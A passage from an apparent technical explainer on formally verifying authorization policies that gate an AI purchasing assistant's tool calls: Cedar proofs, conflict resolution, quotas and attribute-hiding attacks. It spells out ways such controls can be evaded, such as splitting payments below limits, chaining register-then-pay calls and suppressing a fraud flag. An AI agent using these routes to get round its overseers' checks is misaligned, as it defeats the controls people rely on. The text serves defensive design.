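| pay(320, NL-4471) | Allow | Deny | Allow | Run |
| pay(4200, DE-9038) | Deny | Deny | Allow | Wait for approval |
| pay(4200, DE-9038), approved by a manager | Deny | Allow | Allow | Run and notify |
| pay(320, FR-2256), flagged | Deny | Deny | Deny | Refuse |

The code that sends these queries and picks the first Allow is outside Cedar, so proofs about the policies do not cover it. If a programmer reversed the order of the queries, every payment to an unflagged account would wait for a person.

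A gateway could also determine a payment's tier with one query. Cedar policies can carry labels, such as @tier("notify"), and Cedar's response identifies the policies that determined the decision. The gateway could look up those policies' labels and choose the strictest tier. However, according to Cedar's guide to policy syntax, labels have no effect on evaluation. An analysis of the policies would therefore show whether a payment can run but not which tier it gets.

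### One proof, step by step

Suppose the company wants to prove that no payment to a flagged payee runs without a person. In the encoding, this means Cedar never allows payRun or payNotify for an account whose fraud flag is set. The property covers payNotify even though R2 requires a manager's approval, because the manager may have approved the payment before anyone raised the flag.

Testing cannot settle this because the 64-bit amount and the four true-or-false attributes have 2^68 possible combinations, or about 3 × 10^20.

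**Translate the policies.** Let k mean that the payee is known, f that the account has a fraud flag, m that a manager approved the payment and t that the assistant is in a test environment. Let n be the amount. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", Cedar allows the two actions exactly when these formulas are true:

run = ((k ∧ n ≤ 500) ∨ t) ∧ ¬(k ∧ n ≤ 5000 ∧ m) ∧ ¬f

notify = k ∧ n ≤ 5000 ∧ m ∧ ¬f

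The first bracket in "run" comes from the permit policies for R1 and R4, and the two negated parts come from the forbid policies.

**State the property.** For all values of k, f, m, t and n, if f is true, then run and notify are both false.

**Negate it.** The property fails if at least one combination of values satisfies

f ∧ (run ∨ notify)

**An SMT solver checks the negation.** It returns "sat" (satisfiable) if it finds values that make the formula true, and "unsat" if it proves that none exist. Here, run and notify each require ¬f, so the formula could be true only if f were both true and false. The solver therefore returns "unsat", which proves the property for all 2^68 combinations.

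A less careful version of the policies shows what a counterexample looks like. Suppose the developer had not written a forbid policy for R3, but had instead added the condition "no fraud flag" to each permit policy and overlooked R4. The formula for payRun would then be

run = ((k ∧ n ≤ 500 ∧ ¬f) ∨ t) ∧ ¬(k ∧ n ≤ 5000 ∧ m)

The solver now returns "sat" with values such as k = false, f = true, m = false, t = true and n = 0. These values describe a payment to an unknown, flagged account that runs silently in the test environment.

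The company has to decide whether the property or the policy is wrong. If it is safe to ignore fraud flags on test payments, the property was too broad, and the company can restrict it to the real environment. The proof then relies on the environment setting being correct. If it isn't safe, the policy is wrong, and adding a forbid policy that covers every action fixes it.

The same method works for properties about numbers. The solver can prove that, outside the test environment, no payment above 5,000 euros runs without a person involved. But if the company asks whether every payment that runs has a positive amount, the solver returns a counterexample, such as a payment of −320 euros to a known supplier. This is possible because R1 sets only an upper limit and Cedar's whole numbers can be negative. The bank may reject such a payment, but people testing policies with realistic invoices could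 easily miss the case.

Policy authors do not have to write these formulas. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes open-source software that translates policies into formulas, and a command-line tool that compares two sets of policies. To check the property about flagged payees, the company can copy its policies and add to the copy a policy that forbids payRun and payNotify for flagged accounts. If the tool finds the two sets equivalent, the original never allowed such a payment. The tool can also show that raising the limit in R1 to 800 euros makes the set more permissive for payRun and leaves payNotify and payReview unchanged.

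### Soundness and completeness

The proof depends on a correct translation from policies to formulas. If the translation missed a case in which Cedar allows a payment, the solver could report "unsat" (no counterexample) even though a dangerous request exists. An analysis is sound if it reports "no counterexample" only when none exists. It is complete if every counterexample it reports is real. Torlak describes Zelkova as sound but not complete, so its "no counterexample" results are reliable, but some of the counterexamples it reports may be false alarms.

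Cedar allows groups inside other groups, which makes completeness harder. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a policy that requires team A to belong to team B and team B to belong to team A. No valid request can satisfy that condition because Cedar does not permit circular membership, but a solver that lacks this restriction will return the circular arrangement as a counterexample.

Cutler and colleagues rule out teams that belong to themselves, directly or through other teams, but apply this restriction only to the users, teams and other entities that the policies can reach. This finite list is enough to exclude false counterexamples and keeps the problem decidable. A formula about all teams would make the logic undecidable, and the solver might run out of time or return "unknown".

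### What has a machine-checked proof

Cedar's developers have proved some parts of the system correct and rely on tests for others. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) calls their method verification-guided development. The developers wrote a compact model of the engine and validator in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They then proved seven properties, including that a satisfied forbid policy always leads to Deny, that the order of policies makes no difference, that evaluation always ends, and that a policy accepted by the validator never causes a type error.

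The engine that customers use is a separate program, written in Rust for speed and ease of maintenance. Disselkoen and colleagues judged that the tools for verifying Rust were not yet capable enough to prove it correct. Instead, they use differential testing, which means running random policies, data and requests through both versions and looking for differences. Each test target runs for six hours a day, and Hietala (2023) reports about 100 million tests a night in *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language*.

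Work on the proofs revealed four bugs in the validator. Differential testing and related random tests found another 21 bugs across the system, but the developers list nine more that the tests missed. One was a mistake in the Rust engine's operator for checking whether something belongs to a group, which no randomly generated input exposed. The developers have fixed all of these bugs, but the missed ones show that agreement on millions of random inputs is weaker evidence than a proof.

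The analyser needed a separate proof. Cutler and colleagues had proved its translation sound and complete in 2024, but only on paper. Torlak's SymCert provides a machine-checked proof in Lean of the translation, the restrictions on group membership and the step that converts the solver's output into a concrete Cedar request. Torlak used these components to build and verify five analyses, which check whether a set of policies denies or allows every request, whether one set allows everything another does, whether two sets are equivalent and whether two sets have no allowed request in common.

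| Component | Evidence that it is correct | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Lean model of the engine and validator | Machine-checked proofs | 1,673 lines of model, 5,714 of proof |
| Rust engine, validator and parser | Random tests, including comparison with the model where one exists | 15,693 lines |
| SymCert in Lean | Machine-checked proofs, except for the link to the solver | 2,239 lines of model, 21,747 of proof |
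| Rust version of the analyser | Daily differential testing against SymCert | Not published |
| SMT solver | Assumed correct | Outside software |

The proofs for SymCert took 505 hours, compared with 158 hours for the code they cover and its link to the solver. The five analyses then took one working day to write and verify, because they reuse the same components. In tests on eight example applications, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The analyses found redundant or overlapping policies in three of the eight applications.

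A result from the production service therefore depends on the theorems, the correctness of the SMT solver, and the Rust analyser matching the verified version. The last two assumptions seem reasonable for a payment policy, and attackers would find the solver and analyser much harder to influence than an invoice.

### Policy checks in AgentCore

Amazon's AgentCore applies these tools to AI agents' actions. Its gateway receives tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. AgentCore generates a Cedar schema from the tools' descriptions, so a policy can refer to a tool's arguments by name.

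A developer can write policies in Cedar or describe them in English for a language model to translate. The service validates the model's output against the schema, then checks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. AWS gives the example of a refund policy that requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", when its author meant "or". The service uses such errors to guide the model's corrections.

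When someone attaches policies to a gateway, the service analyses the whole set. In another of AWS's examples, one policy lets gold customers receive refunds below 100 dollars, while another forbids refunds below 500 dollars for gold and platinum customers. The second policy leaves the first with no effect, even though each looks reasonable alone. If the service finds such a problem, it rejects the change and reports the reason.

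The analysis can also catch edits that have the opposite of their apparent effect. AWS describes a discount policy with an exception for limited-edition products. An author adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The added condition makes the policy allow more requests. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old version blocked, now gets the discount.

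The gateway also uses the policies to hide tools from the agent, as Uppala's proxy did. It hides any tool that the policies would deny regardless of its arguments.

The invoice rules would need some extra work because they depend on the supplier register and the fraud list. AWS's example policies use information from the user's identity token, the tool's arguments and the current time, so the company would have to supply the register and fraud data in another way or check it behind the gateway.

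The automatic checks would also have accepted the faulty policies that did not account for R4, because their conditions can be met, they neither allow nor deny everything, and each policy has an effect. Finding the mistake requires someone to state that payments to flagged accounts must never run automatically. General checks find policies that make little sense for any company, but they cannot detect when policies differ from what a particular company intended.

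*AutoCedar* (2026) measures how often policies written by language models match what people intended. Its system gives the model feedback from Cedar's validator and analyser and checks the resulting policy against a separate, reviewed statement of the requirements. On 200 tasks with a reference policy, 89% of the policies were equivalent to the reference, compared with 66% when the same model wrote them directly.

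A second test used requests based on written requirements from healthcare, education and conference management. *AutoCedar*'s schemas could express 85.4% of the requests, and its policies decided 99.3% of those correctly. Overall, it decided about 85% of all requests correctly, compared with about 35% for direct generation. Formal feedback clearly helps, but 11% of the policies in the first test still differed from the reference on at least one possible request.

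### What the proof covers

The theorem about flagged payees shows that Cedar denies payRun and payNotify whenever the account's fraud flag is set, for every request and every set of account data that fits the schema. In the earlier notation, it concerns the tier P(c, a) for every tool call c and every possible attribute record a. It does not show that the record a(x) used for a particular payment describes the real situation x.

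According to Cedar's introductory guide, the engine uses the schema to validate policies when someone creates or changes them, not when it evaluates a request. The software that builds each request therefore has to meet the condition about fitting the schema by supplying the right attributes in the right form. Torlak's theorems also assume that the data includes every entity that the policies or the request mention. If entities were missing, nearly all properties of interest could fail.

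Cedar's security guide makes the application's developers responsible for protecting policies, account data and context from attackers. If a criminal persuades someone to remove the fraud flag from FR-2256, Cedar allows pay(320, FR-2256) under R1. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only accounts with the flag set.

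## Conflicting rules and actions that change later decisions

The proof about flagged payees covers one property of one payment at a time, so it doesn't rule out two other problems that the invoice rules allow. A manager's approval can put a payment in a stricter tier, and the assistant can split a large payment into small ones that each stay below a limit.

### Contradiction, shadowing and redundancy

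Two rules contradict each other when the same request satisfies both and they prescribe different results. R3 and R4 contradict each other on every test payment to a flagged payee, because R3 prescribes refusing the payment and R4 prescribes running it. In 1999, the computer scientists Emil Lupu and Morris Sloman divided contradictions into three types, based on whether each rule concerns what someone may do (an authorisation) or must do (an obligation). Mitropoulos, Gouglidis and Giotsas summarise these types in *A Categorization of Policy Conflicts in Distributed Systems and Network Management*.

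| Type | The two rules | Example for the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation conflict | One permits an action, the other prohibits it | R4 runs a test payment that R3 refuses |
| Obligation conflict | One requires an action, the other requires refraining from it | Pay every invoice by its due date; hold all payments during the audit |
| Unauthorised obligation | One requires an action, the other prohibits it | Pay every invoice by its due date; never pay a flagged payee |

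Permission to act does not conflict with an obligation to refrain, because nobody has to use a permission.

Software can find potential contradictions by comparing the subjects, actions and targets of the rules, but finding other conflicts requires knowledge of the business. Lupu and Sloman (1997), in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, give the example of two policies that let the same manager sign cheques and approve payments. Both policies are permissions, so they do not contradict each other, but together they may violate the principle that these duties belong to different people. The purchasing assistant would have the same problem if one rule let it add suppliers to the register and R1 let it pay them.

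A rule is shadowed when rules that take precedence over it decide every request it matches, so it never takes effect. If the company added a rule to run payments of up to 200 euros to flagged payees, R3 would shadow it, and whoever wrote the new rule might believe that it worked.

*Discovery and Resolution of Anomalies in Web Access Control Policies* (Hu, Ahn and Kulkarni, 2013) defines an XACML rule as redundant if every request it matches also matches other rules with the same effect. A rule to run payments of up to 200 euros to known payees would be redundant because R1 already covers them. It would do no harm until someone lowered the limit in R1 to 100 euros and forgot the redundant rule, which would still allow payments of 150 euros to run.

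AWS's command-line tool for Cedar detects both problems but uses different terms. It uses "shadowed permit" for a permit policy that only allows requests another permit policy already allows, which is redundancy in the sense above. It uses "forbid overrides" for cases where a forbid policy completely cancels a permit policy.

Comparing rules in pairs can miss redundancy. Suppose one rule lets payments of up to 300 euros run and another does the same for payments from 300 to 500. A third rule that lets payments from 200 to 400 run is redundant because the first two cover it together, though neither covers it alone. Hu, Ahn and Kulkarni therefore divide all possible requests into segments whose requests all match exactly the same rules. In their example with eight rules, this method finds four redundant rules, while pairwise comparison finds two.

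Segments also show where rules contradict each other, which happens when the rules matching a segment have different effects. The four invoice rules produce 16 segments, including one that no rule matches. In ten of them, the matching rules assign different tiers. Most of these conflicts are intentional, since R3 exists to override the other rules. Hu, Ahn and Kulkarni likewise point out that policy authors sometimes create overlaps on purpose, and that removing every conflict from a policy with hundreds of rules may be impossible. Policy languages therefore need a procedure for resolving conflicts.

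### Combining algorithms

In XACML, combining algorithms do this. Three common ones give these results for two rules:

| First rule | Second rule | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit | Deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Deny | Permit | Deny | Permit | Deny |
| Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Not applicable | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
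| Not applicable | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Errors need a place in this scheme too. Under permit-overrides, according to Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, the documentation of a company that sells policy engines, an error outranks a denial but a permit outranks both. A message on an OASIS mailing list describes deny-overrides as choosing the greatest value in a chain:

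error in a permit rule < permit < error in a deny rule < deny

The same idea works for risk tiers, which already have an order. Deny-overrides becomes choosing the strictest applicable tier (the maximum), and permit-overrides becomes choosing the mildest (the minimum). First-applicable uses the tier of the first rule in the list that applies.

Suppose the assistant proposes pay(4200, FR-2256) in the test environment, without a manager's approval. The payee has a fraud flag and the amount is too high for R1, so only R3 and R4 apply.

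| Method | Tier |
|---|---|
| Strictest wins | Refuse |
| Mildest wins | Run |
| First applicable, with R3 before R4 | Refuse |
| First applicable, with R4 before R3 | Run |

If the mildest tier applied whenever rules conflicted, R3 would be almost useless. In the real environment, a payment of 320 euros to the same flagged payee would run under R1. R3 would have an effect only where no other rule applied, and there it would change "wait" to "refuse".

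First-applicable gives rule authors more control, but the result depends on the order of the list, so a rule inserted at the top can change the tier of calls that other rules had settled. With "strictest wins", order doesn't matter, and a new rule can only maintain or tighten the tier of a call that an existing rule covers. It can make the tier milder for calls that no existing rule covers, because those calls previously had to wait for a person. Cedar provides the same protection for two outcomes, permit and forbid, because a forbid policy overrides any permit.

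This makes exceptions harder to write. If the fraud team clears a single payment to a flagged payee, adding a separate rule to run the payment has no effect, so the exception has to go into R3 itself. *Flexible Resolution of Authorisation Conflicts in Distributed Systems* (Dong, Russello and Dulay, 2008) describes alternatives, such as letting the most specific rule win. In its example, a university department bars students from colour printers, but a narrower rule lets PhD students use them. But this method also lets anyone who can add a narrow rule override a broad prohibition. Ponder2, the system studied in the paper, lets authors mark a rule as "final" so that more specific ordinary rules cannot override it.

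XACML applies one algorithm to all conflicts within a policy. Hu, Ahn and Kulkarni instead let the policy's author choose a result for each conflicting segment, though the author still has to know which result is right. If all the chosen results are denials, their software selects deny-overrides, and if all are permits, it selects permit-overrides. For a mixture, it generally uses first-applicable and reorders the rules to produce the chosen results.

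### When approval makes the tier stricter

"Strictest wins" settles every conflict in the invoice rules, but it also causes the odd result with R1 and R2. A payment of 400 euros to a known, unflagged supplier runs silently if no manager has approved it, but triggers a notice if a manager has.

Neither rule is redundant or shadowed, so a check for those problems would not find this. A list of contradictions would include R1 and R2, but only as one of many overlaps. To find the problem directly, the company can state the property it expects. Let a⁺ be an attribute record with an approval and a⁻ the same record without one. For every payment c, the company wants

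P(c, a⁺) ≤ P(c, a⁻)

where ≤ means "no stricter than". An SMT solver can check this by comparing two copies of the policy that share every value except the approval. For the current rules, it would return a counterexample such as the 400-euro payment.

The repair is to limit R2 to amounts above 500 euros:

| Rule | Condition | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| R2, repaired | The payee is known, the amount is above 500 and at most 5,000, and a manager has approved the payment | Run and notify |

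R1 and R2 can no longer apply to the same payment. The number of segments falls from 16 to 12, and the number with conflicting tiers falls from 10 to 6.

In Cedar, the company has to change two policies, because R2 consists of one policy that permits payNotify and another that forbids payRun. If the company adds the lower limit only to the permit policy, a 400-euro payment that a manager has already approved can run neither silently nor with a notice, so it has to wait for a person. The solver would catch this mistake too, because the approval would move the payment from "run" to "wait".

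Even with both policies corrected, the solver would return one more type of counterexample. In the test environment, R4 lets a payment of 3,000 euros to a known supplier run silently, but R2 adds a notice if a manager has approved the payment. A notice about a test payment is harmless, so the company can restrict the property to the real environment. The property then holds for every payment.

### Payments that add up

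R1 applies to each payment separately. A single payment of 2,000 euros to a known supplier waits for a person unless a manager has approved it, but four payments of 500 euros all run silently. The supplier may have sent four genuine invoices, but a criminal who has taken over the supplier's account could also send four false ones to stay below the limit.

The tier therefore has to depend on earlier payments. Let s be the total that the assistant has paid to an account under R1 during the past seven days, and n the amount of the new payment. The company could add a cumulative limit to R1:

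the payee is known, n ≤ 500 and s + n ≤ 1,000

The first two payments of 500 euros now run. For the third, s + n is 1,500, so R1 does not apply and the payment waits.

We can prove by induction that the weekly total never exceeds 1,000 euros. The total starts at zero. Each payment under R1 raises it from s to s + n, which the rule requires to be at most 1,000, and dropping payments more than seven days old can only lower it. This proof covers payment sequences of any length, whereas a proof about R1's original limit covers only single payments.

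The total must also measure what the company wants to limit. The new condition still admits negative amounts, so a payment of −500 euros would lower s and allow another 500 euros in payments. The rule therefore needs the condition n > 0. The gateway must update the total before it decides the next call. If it checks two payments of 500 euros at the same time when s is 500, both can pass, bringing the total to 1,500.

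A limit per account also allows a payment to be split between accounts. Someone who controls three registered accounts could receive 3,000 euros a week. A limit on the total for all accounts would prevent this but could delay routine payments in a busy week.

### Permissions that run out

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for agents that keeps track of earlier calls. An Agenra permission names an action and the resources it may affect, can restrict the arguments, and has a quota, which counts uses rather than money. A permission for payments between 1 and 500 euros with a quota of two would still cap the total at 1,000 euros, but two payments of 20 euros would also use up the quota.

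Every call needs a matching permission in each of two lists, one for the user and one for the application. A monitor goes through each list in order and deducts the call from the first matching permission that still has capacity. It does this before the tool runs and does not restore the capacity if the tool fails, because a call that appears to fail may still have had an effect. The formal guarantees assume that the monitor handles one call at a time, which rules out two payments being checked against the same total.

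Quotas make policy changes surprisingly risky. Suppose a task requires an agent to delete files A and B once each. The policy lists a permission for one deletion of B, followed by a permission for one deletion of A. Someone then widens the B permission to cover either file.

| Calls | Original list | Widened list |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B, then A | Both succeed | Both succeed |
| Delete A, then B | Both succeed | The deletion of B fails |
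| Delete A twice | The second deletion fails | Both succeed |

With the widened list, deleting A uses up the permission that B needs. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can delete A again but cannot finish its task. The change blocks a legitimate sequence and allows a forbidden one. A check of individual calls would miss this, because the new list covers every call that the old one covered. A test that deleted B first would also miss it.

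The monitor cannot always prevent such losses by choosing permissions more cleverly. Suppose one permission lets the agent delete file A or B, another lets it delete A or C, and each can be used once. When the agent deletes A, the monitor has to use up one of them. If it uses the first, the agent can no longer delete B, and if it uses the second, the agent can no longer delete C. No fixed method of choosing is right in both cases unless the monitor knows which file the agent will need to delete next. Adam Barth and John Mitchell proved this for digital-rights licences in 2006.

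#### Checking a change to the permissions

Shivakumar and colleagues distinguish two properties to check when a policy changes. A change preserves workflows if the new policy accepts every sequence of calls that the old one accepted, assuming the tools return the same results. A policy is safe if it accepts no forbidden sequence. Neither property guarantees the other, so a company that checks only one can miss a failure in the other.

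The proof of preservation uses a simulation, which is a relation between the usage counters of the old and new lists. The relation must hold at the start. Whenever the old list can accept a call, the new list must accept it too, and the relation must still hold afterwards. By induction, every sequence of calls that worked before the change still works after it.

Raising a quota is an example. Let r_i be the remaining capacity of permission i in the old list and r′_i its remaining capacity in the new one. The relation between the lists is r′_i ≥ r_i for every i.

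1. Suppose the old list charges permission j. Then r_j is at least 1, so r′_j is also at least 1, and the new list can accept the call.
2. If the new list also charges j, both capacities fall by one and the relation still holds.
3. If the new list charges an earlier permission k, the old list must have passed over k because r_k was 0. The new capacity r′_k falls by one but cannot go below 0, so the relation holds here too.

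No such relation holds for the widened permission in the file example, because after the agent deletes A, the old list can still accept the deletion of B but the new list cannot.

Adding a permission to the end of a list also preserves workflows, as does swapping two neighbouring permissions that never match the same call. For these changes, Agenra checks the structure of the lists. For other changes, a program outside the verified core proposes a relation and Lean code checks it. A change that fails this check may still preserve every workflow.

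The researchers tested this on 51 changes they wrote themselves, including all 24 orders of a list of four permissions. An independent program explored every sequence and found that 21 changes preserved all workflows and 30 did not. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the other 30. It certified 16 from their structure and five with a proposed relation. In a separate timing test, a check typically took about a tenth of a second. The certification results show that the method can handle varied changes, but not how often it would succeed on changes developers make in practice.

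Agenra certified a real change in Dyad, an open-source AI app builder that had raised its agent's free-message quota from five to ten. Dyad returns quota when a message fails and resets the quota after a time window, but Agenra's model includes neither behavior. The certificate therefore covers only successful messages, sent one after another in a fresh window. A company with a weekly payment limit would have the same problem.

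#### A preserved workflow can still be unsafe

Shivakumar and colleagues also tested an application in which an agent sends a report to one person, at most once. Raising the sending quota from one to two preserves every legitimate workflow, and Agenra certifies the change. But the agent can then send the report a second time if a reviewer approves that call too. At least two of the 21 changes that Agenra correctly certified as preserving workflows violated a separate safety specification.

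Removing permissions can make a policy safe but too restrictive to be useful. In a test with six required file-deletion workflows, the policy allowed nothing forbidden after the permission for A was removed, but only one of the six workflows still worked.

To check safety, Agenra can search the possible sequences of calls up to a chosen length. It reports forbidden sequences and checks whether any useful sequence remains, since a policy that refuses everything would otherwise pass. After the researchers widened a permission in a small model of an application that pays suppliers, a search of up to four steps found a violation in 84 milliseconds.

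The search grows quickly with sequence length. For the report application, checking sequences of up to six steps required about 67,000 visits to possible states and took 0.8 seconds, while checking up to eight steps required 12.3 million visits and took 154 seconds. A clean result depends on the model including every result that the tools can return, and it does not rule out a problem at the ninth step.

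### Actions that change the facts

An Agenra call can use up a permission, but it cannot grant a new one. Many business tools are less restricted. Suppose the purchasing assistant also has a tool register(account), which adds a supplier to the register, and a rule lets this tool run unattended. The assistant can then make two calls:

1. register(FR-7001) makes an unknown payee known.
2. pay(320, FR-7001) runs under R1.

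Each call follows the rules as written, but together they pay an unknown payee without involving a person. This is the conflict of duties that Lupu and Sloman described. It arises because the first call changes an attribute that the second decision depends on.

To exclude all such routes, the company must check whether any sequence of permitted actions can reach a forbidden state. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies this question for permissions. It models them as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. Commands check for certain rights and, if these are present, add or remove rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command checks that a program owns a file and then gives another program the right to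 read it.

The safety question is whether some sequence of commands can give a subject a right that it should not obtain. Harrison and colleagues proved this question undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system and every starting table. It is undecidable because the table can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Cells store the machine's memory, commands carry out its steps, and new subjects extend the memory as needed. If one command grants the forbidden right exactly when the machine halts, an algorithm for safety would also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

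The theorem still allows proofs about particular systems and algorithms for restricted classes of systems. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, but considered this class unrealistic. Their own example of creating a file needs two operations, one to create the file and one to make the creator its owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the original proof of how hard this restricted problem is. Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a different system whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*.

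The simplest decidable case for attribute-based rules has a fixed set of rules, users and resources, and finitely many values for each attribute. The system then has finitely many states, so a program can start from the current state and follow every permitted action until it finds no new states. This search always ends, but it may take too long. For example, 20 accounts with two yes-or-no attributes each have 4^20 possible combinations, or about a trillion.

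Creating new accounts makes the number of states unlimited, but the question remains decidable if the accounts are independent. This means that every decision about an account depends only on that account's attributes and a few shared settings, and that actions that change those settings depend only on the settings. If a sequence of calls leads to a forbidden payment, it then still does so without the calls that concern other accounts. The company can therefore check a single account, which has finitely many states, and apply the result to all of them. A combined spending limit for all accounts would break this independence, because a payment to one supplier could affect the tier of a payment to another.

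Running totals need limits for the same reason. Two counters can imitate any computer program if they can rise and fall, grow without limit, and affect decisions when they reach zero. A system with attributes that work this way can be undecidable even if its accounts never change. Cedar's 64-bit numbers rule this out in theory, but they allow too many values to check one by one. A practical proof therefore needs an argument like the induction for the 1,000-euro limit.

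The original invoice rules don't need a running total, and each payment depends on only one account and the environment setting. A search over one account would quickly find the route from register to pay. If the company puts register in the "wait for human approval" tier, that route requires a person to confirm the new supplier before R1 can apply.

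## Missing context: when withholding a fact lowers the tier

The proofs about the invoice rules assume that the engine has a value for every attribute, but the fraud list may be offline when the assistant proposes pay(320, FR-2256). If the engine treats the missing flag as "no flag", R1 applies instead of R3, and a payment that the company meant to refuse runs silently. A criminal can therefore get the payment through by stopping the engine from reading the fraud list, without having to change the list itself.

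### Attribute-hiding attacks

Crampton and Morisset (2012), in *PTaCL*, describe this as an attribute-hiding attack, in which a user suppresses attributes to get a more favourable decision. In their example, company A lets its own workers read confidential files unless they also work for B, its direct competitor. The full request of a user who works for both contains three facts:

employer = A, employer = B, confidential = true

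The policy denies this request. If she leaves out employer = B, her request is the same as that of an ordinary employee of A, and the policy allows it. She could also leave out both employers. Crampton and Morisset argue that the system must not allow a request for a confidential file if it contains no employer.

Users can withhold attributes most easily when they supply their own, as they often do in open systems, where users aren't known in advance. But attributes also go missing without an attacker. In *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, Griesmayer and Morisset (2013) mention transmission errors, expired certificates and people who withhold an address for privacy. They trace the underlying requirement to Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), who called a policy safe if it grants an incomplete request only when it would also grant the complete one. Harrison and colleagues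 used "safety" for a different property, which concerns how permissions spread, and proved it undecidable.

### How PTaCL evaluates incomplete requests

PTaCL is Crampton and Morisset's own policy language. A request is a set of name-value pairs, and the same name can occur more than once, as "employer" does above. As in XACML, each rule has a target. The simplest kind checks whether attribute n has value v, with three possible results:

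- **Match:** the request contains n with the value v.
- **No match:** the request contains n, but only with other values.
- **Unknown:** the request does not contain n.

An engine without the third result has to treat a missing fraud flag like a flag that says "no".

Evaluating a rule then produces a set of possible decisions, each either allow, deny or not applicable. If the target is unknown, the set contains both the rule's own decision and "not applicable", because the missing value could lead to either. The engine combines two rules by pairing every possible decision of the first with every possible decision of the second, combining each pair, and collecting the results.

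The table shows this for a 320-euro payment to a known payee. It reduces R1 to "allow" and R3 to "deny" and combines them with deny-overrides.

| Fraud flag | R1 | R3 | Combined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | {allow} | {deny} | {deny} | Refuse |
| No | {allow} | {not applicable} | {allow} | Permit |
| Missing | {allow} | {deny, not applicable} | {deny, allow} | Refuse |

The outcome depends on how the system handles a set of several possible decisions. Crampton and Morisset propose a conservative rule that permits a request only if "allow" is the sole possible decision. Griesmayer and Morisset point out that the XACML standard leaves the treatment of inconclusive results to whoever builds the enforcement point. A system that permitted every request for which "allow" was possible would let the attack succeed again.

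The conservative reading sometimes refuses requests that are certain to be acceptable. Suppose one rule allows payments to suppliers in the euro area and another allows payments to suppliers outside it. Every supplier satisfies one of the two, so payment is allowed wherever the supplier is. If the location is missing, though, each rule might be "not applicable". PTaCL evaluates the rules' targets separately, so its result includes the case in which neither rule applies, which is impossible for a real supplier. An engine could avoid this by trying every possible value of the missing attributes, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of missing attributes.

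### Two guarantees against hiding

Decision sets show when a whole attribute is missing, but not when only one of its values is. If the user hides only employer = B, the request still contains another employer, so the target employer = B gives "no match" and the policy allows the request. Crampton and Morisset proved two theorems about what else a policy needs and verified the proofs with Isabelle, a proof checker.

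Let q be the full request and q′ the same request after someone has removed some of its pairs. Write t(q) for the result of target t and p(q) for the set of decisions of policy p. A target is monotonic if, for every such q and q′,

t(q′) = t(q) or t(q′) = unknown

Removing facts can make the result of a monotonic target uncertain, but cannot turn a match into "no match". Theorem 4 states that if every target in a policy is monotonic, then

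p(q) ⊆ p(q′)

Hiding facts can only add possible decisions. Whenever a target becomes unknown, the engine keeps both the decision that would follow from a match and the one that would follow from no match, so the true decision stays in the set. If p(q′) contains only "allow", then p(q) does too, so under the conservative reading the user gains nothing by hiding facts.

The target employer = B is not monotonic, because removing the value B turns a match into "no match". It becomes monotonic if the source of the attribute returns either all of a user's employers or none. The user can then hide both employers, which makes the target unknown, but she cannot hide just one. Crampton and Morisset accept that this assumption may fail where the company has little control over the source, and that partial hiding is hard to detect. PTaCL also lets policy writers mark a target as optional, which turns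 "unknown" into "no match", so marking the fraud flag as optional would bring back the original attack.

Theorem 6 does without the all-or-nothing assumption but restricts how a policy can combine its rules. It uses the order

unknown < no match < match

and calls a target weakly monotonic if t(q′) ≤ t(q) for every q and q′. Every simple target has this property, even if users can hide single values. Suppose all targets in a policy are weakly monotonic, and the policy combines its parts using only PTaCL's "and" and "deny by default", an operator that turns "not applicable" into "deny". Then p(q′) = {allow} implies p(q) = {allow}. If the policy uses only "and" and negation, the theorem guarantees more: whenever q′ leads to a single decision of allow or deny, q leads to the same one.

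The restriction matters because PTaCL's "and" combines "allow" with "not applicable" to give "not applicable", whereas deny-overrides gives "allow". The conservative reading treats "not applicable" as a refusal. This stops the user who hides employer B, but it also stops honest employees of A, because the rule about B does not apply to them either.

Deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable each require all three of PTaCL's policy operators, so Theorem 6 does not cover policies that use them. *PTaCL*, an extended version of the paper (Crampton and Morisset, 2011), shows the problem with two rules under deny-overrides. One rule allows everything, and the other denies any request that contains a particular value. Removing that value from a request that also contains another value of the same attribute turns "deny" into "allow". A company that uses the standard XACML algorithms therefore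 has to rely on Theorem 4, which depends on sources returning all of an attribute's values or none.

### Testing a policy for resistance

Both theorems give sufficient conditions, so a policy that meets neither may still be immune to hiding. Griesmayer and Morisset define the immunity itself. A policy p is resistant if, for every request q and every q′ ⊆ q,

p(q′) = {allow} implies p(q) = {allow}

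They illustrate this with an organisation sponsored by Austria and France, in which nobody may review a document submitted by someone of the same nationality. They compare two policies for a document from an Austrian member. The first denies Austrians and allows everyone else, while the second allows French citizens and denies everyone else.

| Nationalities in the request | Deny Austrians | Allow French citizens |
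|---|---|---|
| None | {allow, deny} | {allow, deny} |
| French | {allow} | {allow} |
| Austrian | {deny} | {deny} |
| French and Austrian | {deny} | {allow} |

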